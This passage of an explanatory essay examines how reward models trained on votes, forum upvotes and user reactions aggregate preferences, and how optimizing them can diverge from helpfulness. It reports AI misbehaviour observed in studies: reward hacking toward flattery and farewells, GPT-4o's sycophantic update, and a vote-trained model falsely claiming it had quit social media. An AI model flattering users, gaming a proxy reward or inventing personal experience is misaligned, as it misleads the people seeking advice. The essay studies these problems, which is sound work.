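Here *n* is the number of replies and *r* is their scores. The left side is larger for a reply with a higher score, so the scores rank the replies by average win rate. These rates are called Borda scores, after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century contemporary of Condorcet. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo had already published this equality in a 1929 paper on tournament results.

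In the example, the average win rates and best-fitting scores are:

| Reply | Average win rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725 | 0.53 |
| Validation | (0.55 + 0.55)/2 = 0.55 | 0 |
| Confrontation | (0.45 + 0)/2 = 0.225 | −0.99 |

The model predicts from these scores that 63 percent of people prefer the plan to validation, but only 45 percent do. More data wouldn't correct this, because no three scores can reproduce all three vote shares.

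*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists passing over a Condorcet winner among the known failures of Borda's rule. It isn't obviously a failure here, because everyone ranks the plan first or second, while 45 percent of voters rank validation last. A developer who wants a reply that few people dislike may therefore prefer the plan. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that this kind of scoring favors bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Neither ranking shows which reply would help the woman most.

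The plan's lead depends on including confrontation, which nobody ranks first, and this is harder to defend. If the developer had compared only validation and the plan, validation would have scored 0.20 higher. The voters who prefer validation could also have put it on top by falsely ranking the plan last, which would have cut the plan's average win rate to 0.45.

Near-copies of a reply can change the result too. Suppose the developer's model had written nine almost identical plans, and voters were evenly divided between any two of them. Each plan's average win rate would fall to 0.545, and validation would come first with 0.55. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies that are very similar to many others. Somebody still has to decide how to measure similarity, because "look for another job, then decide" may be close to "decide, then look for another job"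 in wording but not in meaning.

### Hidden differences between annotators

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that reward training also follows Borda's rule when votes depend on information the reward model isn't given. The paper calls this information hidden context, which includes who the annotator is, which instructions she followed and even the day of the week. The model has to give each reply a single score, so it averages the win rates over all these differences.

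In their example, a company trains a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. It asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Suppose, for illustration, that seeing the information leaves 80 percent of users 1 point worse off and the other 20 percent 20 points better off. The average user gains 3.2 points, but users vote against the information 80 to 20. A reply that told the woman how to keep her health insurance could lose votes on a forum in the same way.

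Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden differences amount to random variation of the same kind for every reply, the reward model still ranks replies by average benefit, apart from some unusual cases. But they prove that no method can recover that ranking in general, however many comparisons it has, because a comparison doesn't record how much a person cares.

### When reward training departs from Borda's rule

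Developers rarely compare all pairs equally often. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, points out that oversampling some kinds of reply changes the counting rule. If nobody had compared the plan with confrontation, the plan would have lost its easiest wins, and validation would have come first. Halpern and colleagues prove that the link to Borda's rule holds for any pattern of preferences, including the one in the example, so the chapter is too pessimistic when it warns that the link breaks if preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

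A more serious limit is that real reward models compute scores from the text, so they can't adjust one reply's score without affecting others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and others that a simple model of this kind can rank a reply above one that every annotator prefers. In principle, such a model could rank confrontation above the plan.

Many developers replace the vote shares with majority labels before training. In the example, validation would then be labeled the winner in both of its comparisons, and the reward model would put it first. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on majority labels always gives the Condorcet winner the highest score if there is one. The drawback is that a majority of 55 percent produces the same label as one of 95 percent.

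Xiao and colleagues find that training also picks the Condorcet winner when each pair has only one label, as in many datasets, and they offer this as an explanation of why the method works well in practice. But the winner according to the recorded labels may differ from the winner among all the voters. If a different random voter labeled each of the three pairs in the example, the plan would win both of its comparisons 45 percent of the time, and validation would win both of its own only 30 percent of the time. In the remaining 25 percent of cases, the labels would form a cycle and there would be no winner.

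Such cycles can also appear in the views of a whole population. If a third of voters rank three replies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Each reply has an average win rate of one half, so a reward model scores all three equally, as it would if nobody cared which reply the woman got. Xiao and colleagues note that even with three annotators, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of replies grows.

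One proposed fix is to change the weights in the training objective. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that suitable weights can make a reward model match unanimous preferences and consistent majority rankings.

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of replies that at least half of people would prefer, on average, to any other mix, rather than giving each reply a single score. With the cycle above, the model would give each reply a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that this method has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average benefit when each person makes one comparison. But if there is a Condorcet winner, the ideal mix contains only that reply. The model would therefore always give the woman validation, even though 45 percent of voters like it least.

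### What one score leaves out

Suppose annotators compare "leave" with "stay" and split 61 to 40, which again gives a score difference of 0.42. They may all be unsure, each with a 60 percent chance of choosing "leave" on a given day. Or 60 percent of them may be sure that she should leave and the rest equally sure that she should stay. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the score difference, which hides whether people are unsure or divided.

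A developer who collects only one comparison per person can't tell these cases apart. It would help to put the same choice to each annotator again in different words, because hesitant annotators would repeat their first answer about 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and confident ones would always repeat it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that finding out which types of annotator a group contains requires rankings of three or more replies, not just comparisons of two.

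The score also omits the voters' reasons. If the woman has plenty of savings, she can ignore a comment that warns her about money, but the reward model can't remove the votes of people who had that worry.

The score also does not show how many people voted. With 61 votes to 40, a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from 0.02 to 0.82, and with 610 to 400, it runs from 0.30 to 0.55. Even these intervals assume that the votes are independent. A small difference in scores can therefore come from a small sample, from hesitant voters or from confident voters who disagree.

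Later training can turn a narrow vote into confident advice. In the standard setup, the trained model ideally gives each reply with a probability proportional to its original probability times *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's score and *β* sets how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose the model originally said "leave" and "stay" equally often, and "leave" scores 0.42 higher. The trained model will then say "leave" 60 percent of the time if *β* is 1, which matches the vote, and about 99 percent of the time if *β* is 10.

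### Reward models that keep the spread of opinion

A reward model can estimate a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested two such models on a dataset in which half of the comparisons recorded which reply was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful. The models had no information about which criterion the annotators had used. One model estimated an average score and a spread for each reply, while the other assigned probabilities to a set of possible scores.

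The researchers then checked how often each model scored a harmful reply higher than a safe one in response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. They also tried cautious versions of the models, which judged each reply by a score near the bottom of that reply's range of scores.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
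| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Set of possible scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Set of possible scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both new models did worse than the ordinary one until the researchers made their scoring cautious, so keeping the range of scores didn't help by itself. But the models did detect the hidden criterion. In the model that represents scores with an average and a spread, differences between the replies explained 53 percent of the variation in scores on the mixed data, compared with 89 percent on the helpfulness data alone and 77 percent on the harmlessness data alone.

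Caution makes sense when disagreement is a sign of danger. It is less suitable for the woman's question, because people have good reasons to disagree about both "leave" and "stay". A cautious model might score "talk it over with someone you trust" above both because few people would object to it, but that answer may not help her much.

Fang and colleagues object to models that estimate an average and a spread because comparisons alone can't determine the scale of either. If two replies have average scores of 2 and 1 and a spread of 1 each, the model predicts that the better one will win 76 percent of the time. It makes the same prediction for averages of 20 and 10 with a spread of 10 each. Their solution adds two rough judgments about each reply, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. The share of favorable judgments at each threshold is enough to determine both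 the average and the spread. This improved results on four datasets where annotators disagreed. But the extra judgments came from other reward models and from ratings by AI judges, so they may introduce those models' biases.

A single average and spread also describes divided opinion badly. If half of annotators give "quit tomorrow" a 1 and half give it a 5, the average is 3, a rating that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that human ratings often form clusters or opposite poles, and presents a reward model whose distribution of scores can have several peaks. Multiple peaks appeared more often on examples where people disagreed more. A developer can use them to detect divided opinion, but not to identify the people behind each peak.

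### Reward models for groups and individuals

A developer who knows who cast each vote can train a separate reward model for each group. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) combines models of different communities, such as Democrats and Republicans, weighting each by its community's share of the population. It acknowledges that this assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. Separate models also help only if the groups tend to vote differently on the question. On r/AmItheAsshole, being the same gender as the asker changed a voter's chance of clearing her by only about 3 percentage points, so separate models for men and women would miss most of the disagreement there.

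*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping each annotator's judgments, which it says helps most when disagreement follows patterns. A developer can then test whether a model predicts how particular people vote or which people tend to disagree with each other, as well as the overall vote shares.

Researchers can also look for several points of view without first sorting people into groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a small set of reward models that together reproduce the vote shares. For the three replies to the woman, two reward models are enough to match all three vote shares exactly. One ranks validation first and has a weight of 55 percent, and the other ranks the plan first and has a weight of 45 percent. In the paper's experiments, such sets matched people's votes better than the best possible single reward model.

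But the models in such a set may not correspond to real groups. For example, voters split evenly on every pair of replies if half of them have one ranking and half have its exact reverse, but also if all possible rankings are equally common.

A developer can go further and estimate a reward model for each person. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes each person's preferences as a mixture of a few shared patterns. Earlier work found that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate someone's mixture. A selection of these models then acts as a jury. Each model ranks the candidate replies, and a voting rule openly chosen by the developer picks the winner. Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the reply with the fewest first choices, because near-copies of a reply can't change the result. In the woman's case, instant-runoff voting would pick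 validation at once because 55 percent of voters rank it first, whereas Borda's rule would pick the plan.

Choosing the rule openly is an advantage because people can inspect the choice and argue about it. But there is still little evidence for the method. Freedman tested it on simulated annotators with values meant to resemble those of different centuries, so it isn't clear how well the personal models would represent real people.

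If the woman had made enough comparisons herself, a developer could also skip the jury and train a model on her preferences alone, which would reflect her taste better than any crowd vote. But Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. A model trained this way might learn how much she likes validation and keep offering it even when she needed the plan.

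## What models learned from forum votes and user reactions

A reward model can predict votes on advice well and still be a poor guide to how good the advice is. If forum members tend to upvote confident, friendly replies, a model that learns this pattern will predict their votes whether or not such replies help the asker. Researchers therefore need to check both whether the model predicts new votes and whether its scores agree with some independent sign of good advice. Most experiments on personal advice have checked vote prediction more thoroughly.

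### Predicting which reply wins

*AdvisorQA* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,350 requests for advice on everyday problems, most of them from the Reddit forum LifeProTips. One asker wants to find out his girlfriend's ring size, and another sleeps through alarms. The average thread has 8.9 replies, which together received about 164 upvotes.

The researchers trained a reward model on the order of the replies by upvotes. They used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings of more than two replies. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best reply of all, then the best of the rest, and so on. If *h*ₖ is the score of the reply in place *k*, the probability of a ranking of *K* replies is

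$$P(\text{ranking})=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{h_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{K}e^{h_i}}$$

For three replies with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first wins with probability 0.67 and the second then beats the third with probability 0.73, so this order has a probability of about 0.49.

On new threads, the reward model had to pick the reply with more upvotes. Ten human raters did the same for a sample of 300 comparisons.

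| Who or what chose | Top reply over second | Top reply over last |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4, not trained on these votes | 54.0% | 66.3% |
| Reward model trained on the top five replies | 57.5% | 66.6% |
| Human raters | 66.7% | 83.3% |

Training on the votes helped a little with the hardest choice, between the two most popular replies, and hardly at all with the easier one. A reward model trained on every reply did slightly worse than one trained on the top five. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the unreliable order of low-scoring replies.

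They also take the raters' 67 percent as evidence that upvotes are a good proxy for helpfulness, and point out that it resembles the ratio of upvotes between the top two replies. The top reply gets 71 upvotes on average and the second gets 32, so the top one has 69 percent of their combined votes. The raters therefore chose much as a random forum voter might have. This is good evidence that upvotes reflect what readers like, but the raters were also readers, and nobody asked the man with the ring which reply had worked.

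### Predicting how a crowd divides

A model can also try to predict what share of people will take each side of a dilemma on r/AmItheAsshole. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared language models' judgments with 51,776 human verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from the forum. They used only YTA and NTA verdicts, treating these as "unacceptable" and "acceptable". To make it harder for models to rely on memorized forum content, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts and kept only those it no longer recognized as being from the forum.

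One study asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts, about 32 on average, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the human share. When nearly everyone on the forum agreed, the two shares were close. When the forum was almost evenly divided, GPT models missed the human share by about 34 percentage points and a panel of different models missed it by about 30. Even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time in these cases, usually "acceptable". A gap of 34 points could mean, for example, that people split 60 to 40 and the model gave the majority's verdict 94 times in 100.

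Across all the dilemmas, the average gap was about 25 points for GPT models and 22 for the panel. These averages are hard to interpret on their own because the dilemmas ranged fairly evenly from a 50–50 split to full agreement. With that spread, a model that always gave the majority verdict would have an average gap of about 25 points, and so would one that tossed a coin. The majority-verdict model would miss by about 5 points on the most one-sided dilemmas and 45 on the most divided, while the coin-tossing model would do the reverse. The real models were more like the majority-verdict model, which suggests that they had learned more about which side tends to win than about the size of its majority.

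Russo and colleagues reduced the gap by giving the models values to judge by, such as honesty or autonomy, in roughly the proportions in which people mention them on each topic. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and on the most divided dilemmas it fell from 31 to 5. Coin flips would also produce a gap of about 5 points on those dilemmas, so that improvement could have come from making the answers more random. The overall average is better evidence, because random answers would have done much worse on the dilemmas where people agreed.

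Part of the original gap may come from the rewriting, since people had judged the posts before they were rewritten. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from the same forum. Retelling the same conflict from a different point of view, without the forum's jargon, changed the verdict 24.3 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for trivial edits. Verdicts were least stable on morally ambiguous posts, where Russo and colleagues found the largest gaps. Newer models may be more stable than the ones in either study.

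### What the forum's votes rewarded

Kim and colleagues also examined what their reward model had learned to score highly. They took 300 cases in which it and GPT-4 picked different replies as the more popular one, and asked raters for the main reason the winning reply was better.

| Main reason | When the reward model was right | When GPT-4 was right |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 33% | 18% |
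| Creativity | 18% | 3% |
| Empathy | 16% | 7% |
| Constructiveness | 14% | 24% |
| Readability | 4% | 21% |
| Ethics | 2% | 20% |

The reward model had learned to give high scores to clever tricks that people can try at once. In the thread about alarms, for example, a reply recommending a very loud alarm clock with a vibrating pad got 68 upvotes. A suggestion to drink water before bed, so that the asker would have to get up, got 10, and "just get up" got none. The model works well for a developer who wants to know what LifeProTips readers like, but it is a weaker basis for judging whether the woman should leave her job, where the most useful reply may be neither quick nor clever.

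Votes also depend on wording. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Language of Approval*, analyzed 11 million posts from 100 Reddit forums, controlling for the author's reputation, the time of posting and the forum. Each standard deviation increase in clarity raised the odds of a high score by about 40 percent, while tentative language lowered them. Their estimates assume that no unmeasured difference between posts explains the pattern, and they studied posts rather than replies. If replies follow the same pattern, an honest answer such as "it depends on your savings" would get fewer votes, and a reward model trained on those votes would learn to score it lower.

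### Training models to win votes

Next, Kim and colleagues used the votes to train two small language models, Llama 2 and Mistral. They first trained each model to imitate forum replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then trained it further in one of two ways. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), the model wrote its own replies and learned to raise their reward-model scores. With direct preference optimization (DPO), it learned directly from the ranked forum replies.

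In 72 percent of comparisons, human raters preferred the replies of the version further trained with DPO to those of the version that had only imitated the forum. For the version further trained with PPO, the figure was 69 percent. But in the main experiment, the PPO version of Llama also became less safe than the original model, scoring 0.63 compared with 0.78 on a classifier that rates harmlessness from 0 to 1.

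It would be easy to conclude that crowds vote for harmful advice. However, the researchers had deliberately taken 1,350 of the 9,350 training threads from UnethicalLifeProTips, a sister forum whose rules allow only unethical tips. They then varied the share of these threads:

| Share of unethical threads | After imitation | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
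| 10% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 14% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Without the unethical threads, all three versions were safer than the original model. The drop to 0.63 is therefore evidence about mixing two forums, but little evidence about votes on ordinary advice. Voters on the unethical forum correctly followed its rules by upvoting the best unethical tip, so a developer would be mistaken to treat their votes and those from LifeProTips as answers to the same question.

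The table gives a smaller reason for concern about ordinary votes. In every row, including the one with no unethical threads, PPO made the model 3 to 8 points less safe than imitation alone. But if the reward model had learned from the unethical forum, even the drop in that row might not reflect ordinary voters. The classifier learned what counts as harmful from these two forums, so it may miss other kinds of harm.

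Training on forum replies can also teach a model to claim experiences it never had, which a harmlessness score wouldn't catch. When asked how to spend less time on a phone, the PPO version of Llama replied that it had gone a full year without social media. Gilbert's experiments suggest that a report from someone who has made a choice can be valuable evidence, but a model trained on popular replies can imitate the style of such a report without having made the choice. If it told the woman that it had left a similar job and never regretted it, she would be worse informed than before.

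### Votes from a mental health forum

Votes might be a better guide in a community with strict norms about how to help. Kim, Ajit and colleagues tried this in *LLUMI* (2026) with r/SuicideWatch, a closely moderated forum for people in crisis. They trained a version of Mistral to imitate 42,503 well-scored comments, then used DPO on 4,390 pairs of replies. Some pairs set a high-scoring comment against a low-scoring one, and others set a popular human comment against a reply by the model.

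Crowdworkers then rated replies on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Forum comments | Vote-trained model | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 3.68 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Empathy | 2.93 | 4.36 | 4.27 |
| Connection | 2.69 | 3.98 | 3.87 |
| Actionability | 2.28 | 4.04 | 4.39 |
| Safety | 3.15 | 4.47 | 4.52 |

The model did far better than comments from the forum whose votes it had learned from, but it isn't clear that the votes were the reason. GPT-5-nano did about as well without this training, and the raters didn't see any replies from the original Mistral. Perhaps most models that write in full, polite sentences would have beaten the forum's comments.

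The researchers trained a second version on 675 pairs drawn from the crowdworkers' ratings. Its scores were within about 1 percent of GPT-5-nano's on average, but the model learned from direct ratings as well as votes.

Kim, Ajit and colleagues warn that upvotes may reflect "what feels good to bystanders" rather than what helps the person in distress. Their test has the same limitation, because its crowdworkers were bystanders too. The study didn't follow anyone in distress to see whether the replies helped.

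### A better predictor and a worse teacher

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used the scores of about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities to teach models to judge what suits a conversation. They labeled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40 percent of the score of the comment it answered, which allows for differences in community size. A small reward model trained to predict this label was right about 71 percent of the time on new comments.

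They then used it to train six language models with PPO. In one condition, the models trained on ordinary chat prompts with no Reddit text, so the votes could influence them only through the reward. In the other, the models trained on Reddit conversations.

All six models got slightly better at a humor test in both conditions. Without Reddit text, five of the six also became less toxic. But all six did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Their scores on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a percentage point, so Scott and Roberts doubt that the models had simply forgotten facts. They suggest that Reddit scores favor misconceptions over accuracy.

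That is plausible, but PPO might have had the same effect with some other reward, and the study had no comparison that could rule this out. The abstract also describes a consistent loss of factual accuracy in all conditions, but with Reddit text only three of the six models became less truthful, while the other three became more truthful.

In another test, Scott and Roberts also told the reward model which community each comment came from and when its author had posted it. This made its predictions better, raising its accuracy by 3 to 4 percent. But when they used it to train Falcon 1B, one of the six models, the results were worse:

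| Measure for Falcon 1B | Before training | Original reward model | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humor (higher is better) | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 |

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users or flatter them. These results likely arose because the community and the time of day help predict a reply's score but not its quality. If ten replies answer the woman's question in the same forum at the same hour, this information can't help to choose between them. A reward model that relies on it may give less weight to what the replies say.

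The evidence is thin, because the researchers tested only two models this way and the other one had mixed results. But it fits earlier findings. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models didn't necessarily produce better language models. A developer who picks the reward model that best predicts votes may therefore be picking the wrong one.

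### Hearts and farewells

Chatbot users also vote by reacting to replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict which replies would receive a heart ("love") reaction. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. Only about 1 reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so they built a training set of a million replies in which 10 percent had hearts.

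The reward model predicted users' heart reactions very well. It scored a reply with a heart higher than one without 85 percent of the time. Its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how many hearts real users gave those versions.

Yet the replies the reward model scored highest were often warm farewells, and it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The model had learned only that goodbyes and good conversations go together, and a goodbye may be a sign that a conversation went well without being the reason it did.

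The researchers then trained chatbots on a mix of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Training on hearts led users to give more of them, mostly for role-play, relationship support and companionship. The replies became more cheerful, and one answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. But the helpfulness score from a separate reward model, based on annotators' preferences, fell by 16 percent in the last version. The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

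Because hearts are so rare, a 28 percent increase means only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Over the same number of replies, "bye" appeared about 2,080 more times.

### Why optimization widens the gap

A reward model learns from existing replies. Training a language model on the reward model's scores then leads it to write more of any kind of reply that the reward model overrates, even if that kind was too rare at first to matter.

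The woman could get three kinds of reply. A sensible plan has a usefulness of 1 and a reward score of 1. A vague reply has 0 for both. Flattery does harm, so its usefulness is −1, but people enjoy it, so its reward score is 1.5. Before training, the model writes a plan 30 percent of the time, a vague reply 69 percent and flattery 1 percent. As before, training reweights each reply's probability by *e*^(*βr*), so a larger *β* favors high scores more strongly.

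| *β* | Plans | Flattery | Average score | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 71% | 6% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 70% | 29% | 1.13 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 17% | 83% | 1.42 | −0.66 |

The average score rises with each row of the table. Usefulness rises at first, because plans replace vague replies, but it then falls as flattery replaces plans, and a developer who watched only the score would miss the decline.

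Testing the reward model beforehand wouldn't reveal much of a problem either. If the developer tested it on pairs of replies from the original model, with each pair containing two different kinds of reply, it would rank about 95 percent of them correctly, because flattery would rarely appear. Its accuracy would be much lower on the trained model's replies.

Collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't help if people vote for flattery. The reward model could match every reply's average win rate perfectly, as Borda's rule requires, and still lead the language model to the last row of the table. The developer needs other evidence of usefulness to decide when to stop. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only for replies that also have a high helpfulness score. This could limit "bye" to the ends of conversations, though how well it works would depend on how well the score measures helpfulness.

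### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the update had made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback can favor agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Users usually give a thumbs-up before they find out whether the advice was any good.

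OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company sided with the users. The user trials relied on measures such as thumbs ratings and preferences between replies. If people's ratings had helped make the model sycophantic, more ratings of the same kind were unlikely to expose the problem. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it says it hadn't fully recognized how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

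OpenAI had altered several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of users, so this account doesn't establish how much of the change was due to the ratings. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

Later research suggests that preferences aren't the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) also found that at every stage tested after pretraining, models drop a stated answer when a user objects.

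The two studies had different results for models that had only been pretrained. Yao and colleagues found little of this behavior in them, while Yang and colleagues found that they gave up correct answers even more often than fine-tuned models. Pretrained models don't hold conversations well, so the result may depend on how researchers test them. Neither study rules out OpenAI's explanation, since ratings from ChatGPT users may differ from the preferences used to train these open models.

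Who votes, and in what role, seems to matter a good deal. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly replies in three preference datasets validated the user. Overall, people preferred the more validating reply only slightly more often than the less validating one. The results differed much more when a user had made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter:

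| Dataset | Who chose between the replies | How much more often the more validating reply won |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users, judging replies in their own conversations | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a study of diverse values | −2.3 points |

The datasets also contain different questions and replies, so the voter's role may not explain the whole difference. But it makes sense that people would be most forgiving of flattery when it is aimed at them. In the KARMA experiment, where most votes came from bystanders, training without Reddit text made five of the six models less sycophantic, although the overall effect wasn't statistically significant.

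Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data separately for cases where the user is right and where the user is wrong, then reweighting the data if it favors agreement too often when the user is wrong. A developer can look up who is right about a factual claim, but for a question like the woman's, votes can't establish when agreeing with her would be a mistake, so somebody has to decide that first.

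## Testing the votes against expert judgment and later outcomes

Suppose a reward model picks the majority's choice on new forum posts 90 percent of the time, and its misses are unrelated to whether the majority is right. If the majority is right for 80 percent of askers, the model is right for 74 percent (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). If the majority is right for 40 percent, the model is right for 42 percent. A developer who tests the model against votes would measure 90 percent accuracy in both cases.

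More votes on the same post wouldn't settle the matter, because a misleading post can lead voters to agree on the wrong answer. To find out whether voters are right, somebody has to compare their votes with other evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments by blinded experts | Whether people with relevant experience also prefer the popular reply | Experts usually read the same post and don't see what happens next |
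| The asker's later report | How her life went and how she feels about it | She can't compare it with the life she didn't choose |
| Outcomes of randomized choices | Whether a choice makes people better off on average | The average may not apply to her, and few people will let chance decide |

### Blinded experts

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had blinded experts judge replies to 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum about habits and self-control. The experts didn't know who wrote each reply. For each post, they judged the top-scoring comment, the comment at the 90th percentile of the thread's scores, and replies from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.

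The 161 raters had jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, counseling, personal training and human resources. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but concede that the word may not strictly fit. Each rater read two posts, scored the four replies to each post on six seven-point scales, and then ranked the replies.

The raters judged the top comment better than the 90th-percentile comment on every scale. They couldn't see the scores, so they weren't just following the crowd. This is decent evidence that votes can pick out the better of two popular replies. But the raters preferred the models' replies over both comments, even though they found those replies more eager to please.

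A smaller check gives an idea of the size of the gap. Three of the researchers rated replies to 20 newer posts, which were too recent to be in GPT-4o's training data:

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Top comment | 90th-percentile comment | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to be effective | 4.73 | 4.07 | 5.98 |
| Clear and thorough | 4.62 | 3.70 | 6.35 |
| Supportive and respectful | 5.03 | 4.37 | 6.57 |
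| Tailored to the asker | 5.00 | 4.20 | 5.92 |
| Would seek advice from this source again | 4.67 | 3.80 | 6.33 |
| More pleasing than objective (lower is better) | 3.45 | 3.28 | 5.03 |

On the first five scales, the top comment led the 90th-percentile comment by 0.7 to 0.9 points, about half of GPT-4o's average lead over the top comment. The researchers also ranked the three replies, giving 3 points to the best, 2 to the next and 1 to the worst. GPT-4o averaged 2.72, the top comment 1.88 and the 90th-percentile comment 1.40. These averages imply that the top comment ranked above the 90th-percentile comment between 60 and 83 percent of the time. These figures are rough because they come from 20 posts and three raters, who were also running the study.

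The raters in both tests judged how good the advice seemed, but nobody checked whether it helped the askers. The raters also knew only what was in the post, so an asker who left out something important would have misled both them and the voters. Expert judgment is a stronger check when the experts know more than the voters, for instance because they have interviewed the asker.

The wording of the question also affected the results. In a second study, 49 raters compared edited versions of human and GPT-4o replies to 25 of the posts. When asked which reply was most effective overall, they most often preferred human comments that a language model had revised. When asked which would do the most good over several months, they ranked the same comments third of four, behind both edited versions of GPT-4o's advice. A developer checking votes against expert opinion therefore has to decide which of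 these questions the votes should answer.

Length may have affected the rankings too. The revised human comments averaged 317 words, compared with 113 for the originals and 191 for GPT-4o's unedited replies. Human comments edited to follow earlier raters' suggestions stayed at about 120 words and came last in both rankings. Raters may reward thorough replies that a tired asker would not finish reading.

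### The asker's own rating

The asker knows her situation better than any expert, but her opinion of the advice isn't necessarily a better test, because people can rate advice highly for telling them what they want to hear.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being the asker in a conflict from r/AmItheAsshole where the forum had found the asker in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed the asker's behavior or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either endorse or disapprove of the participant's behavior.

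The table shows how the flattering replies changed participants' answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical ones.

| Experiment | Quality of the reply | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
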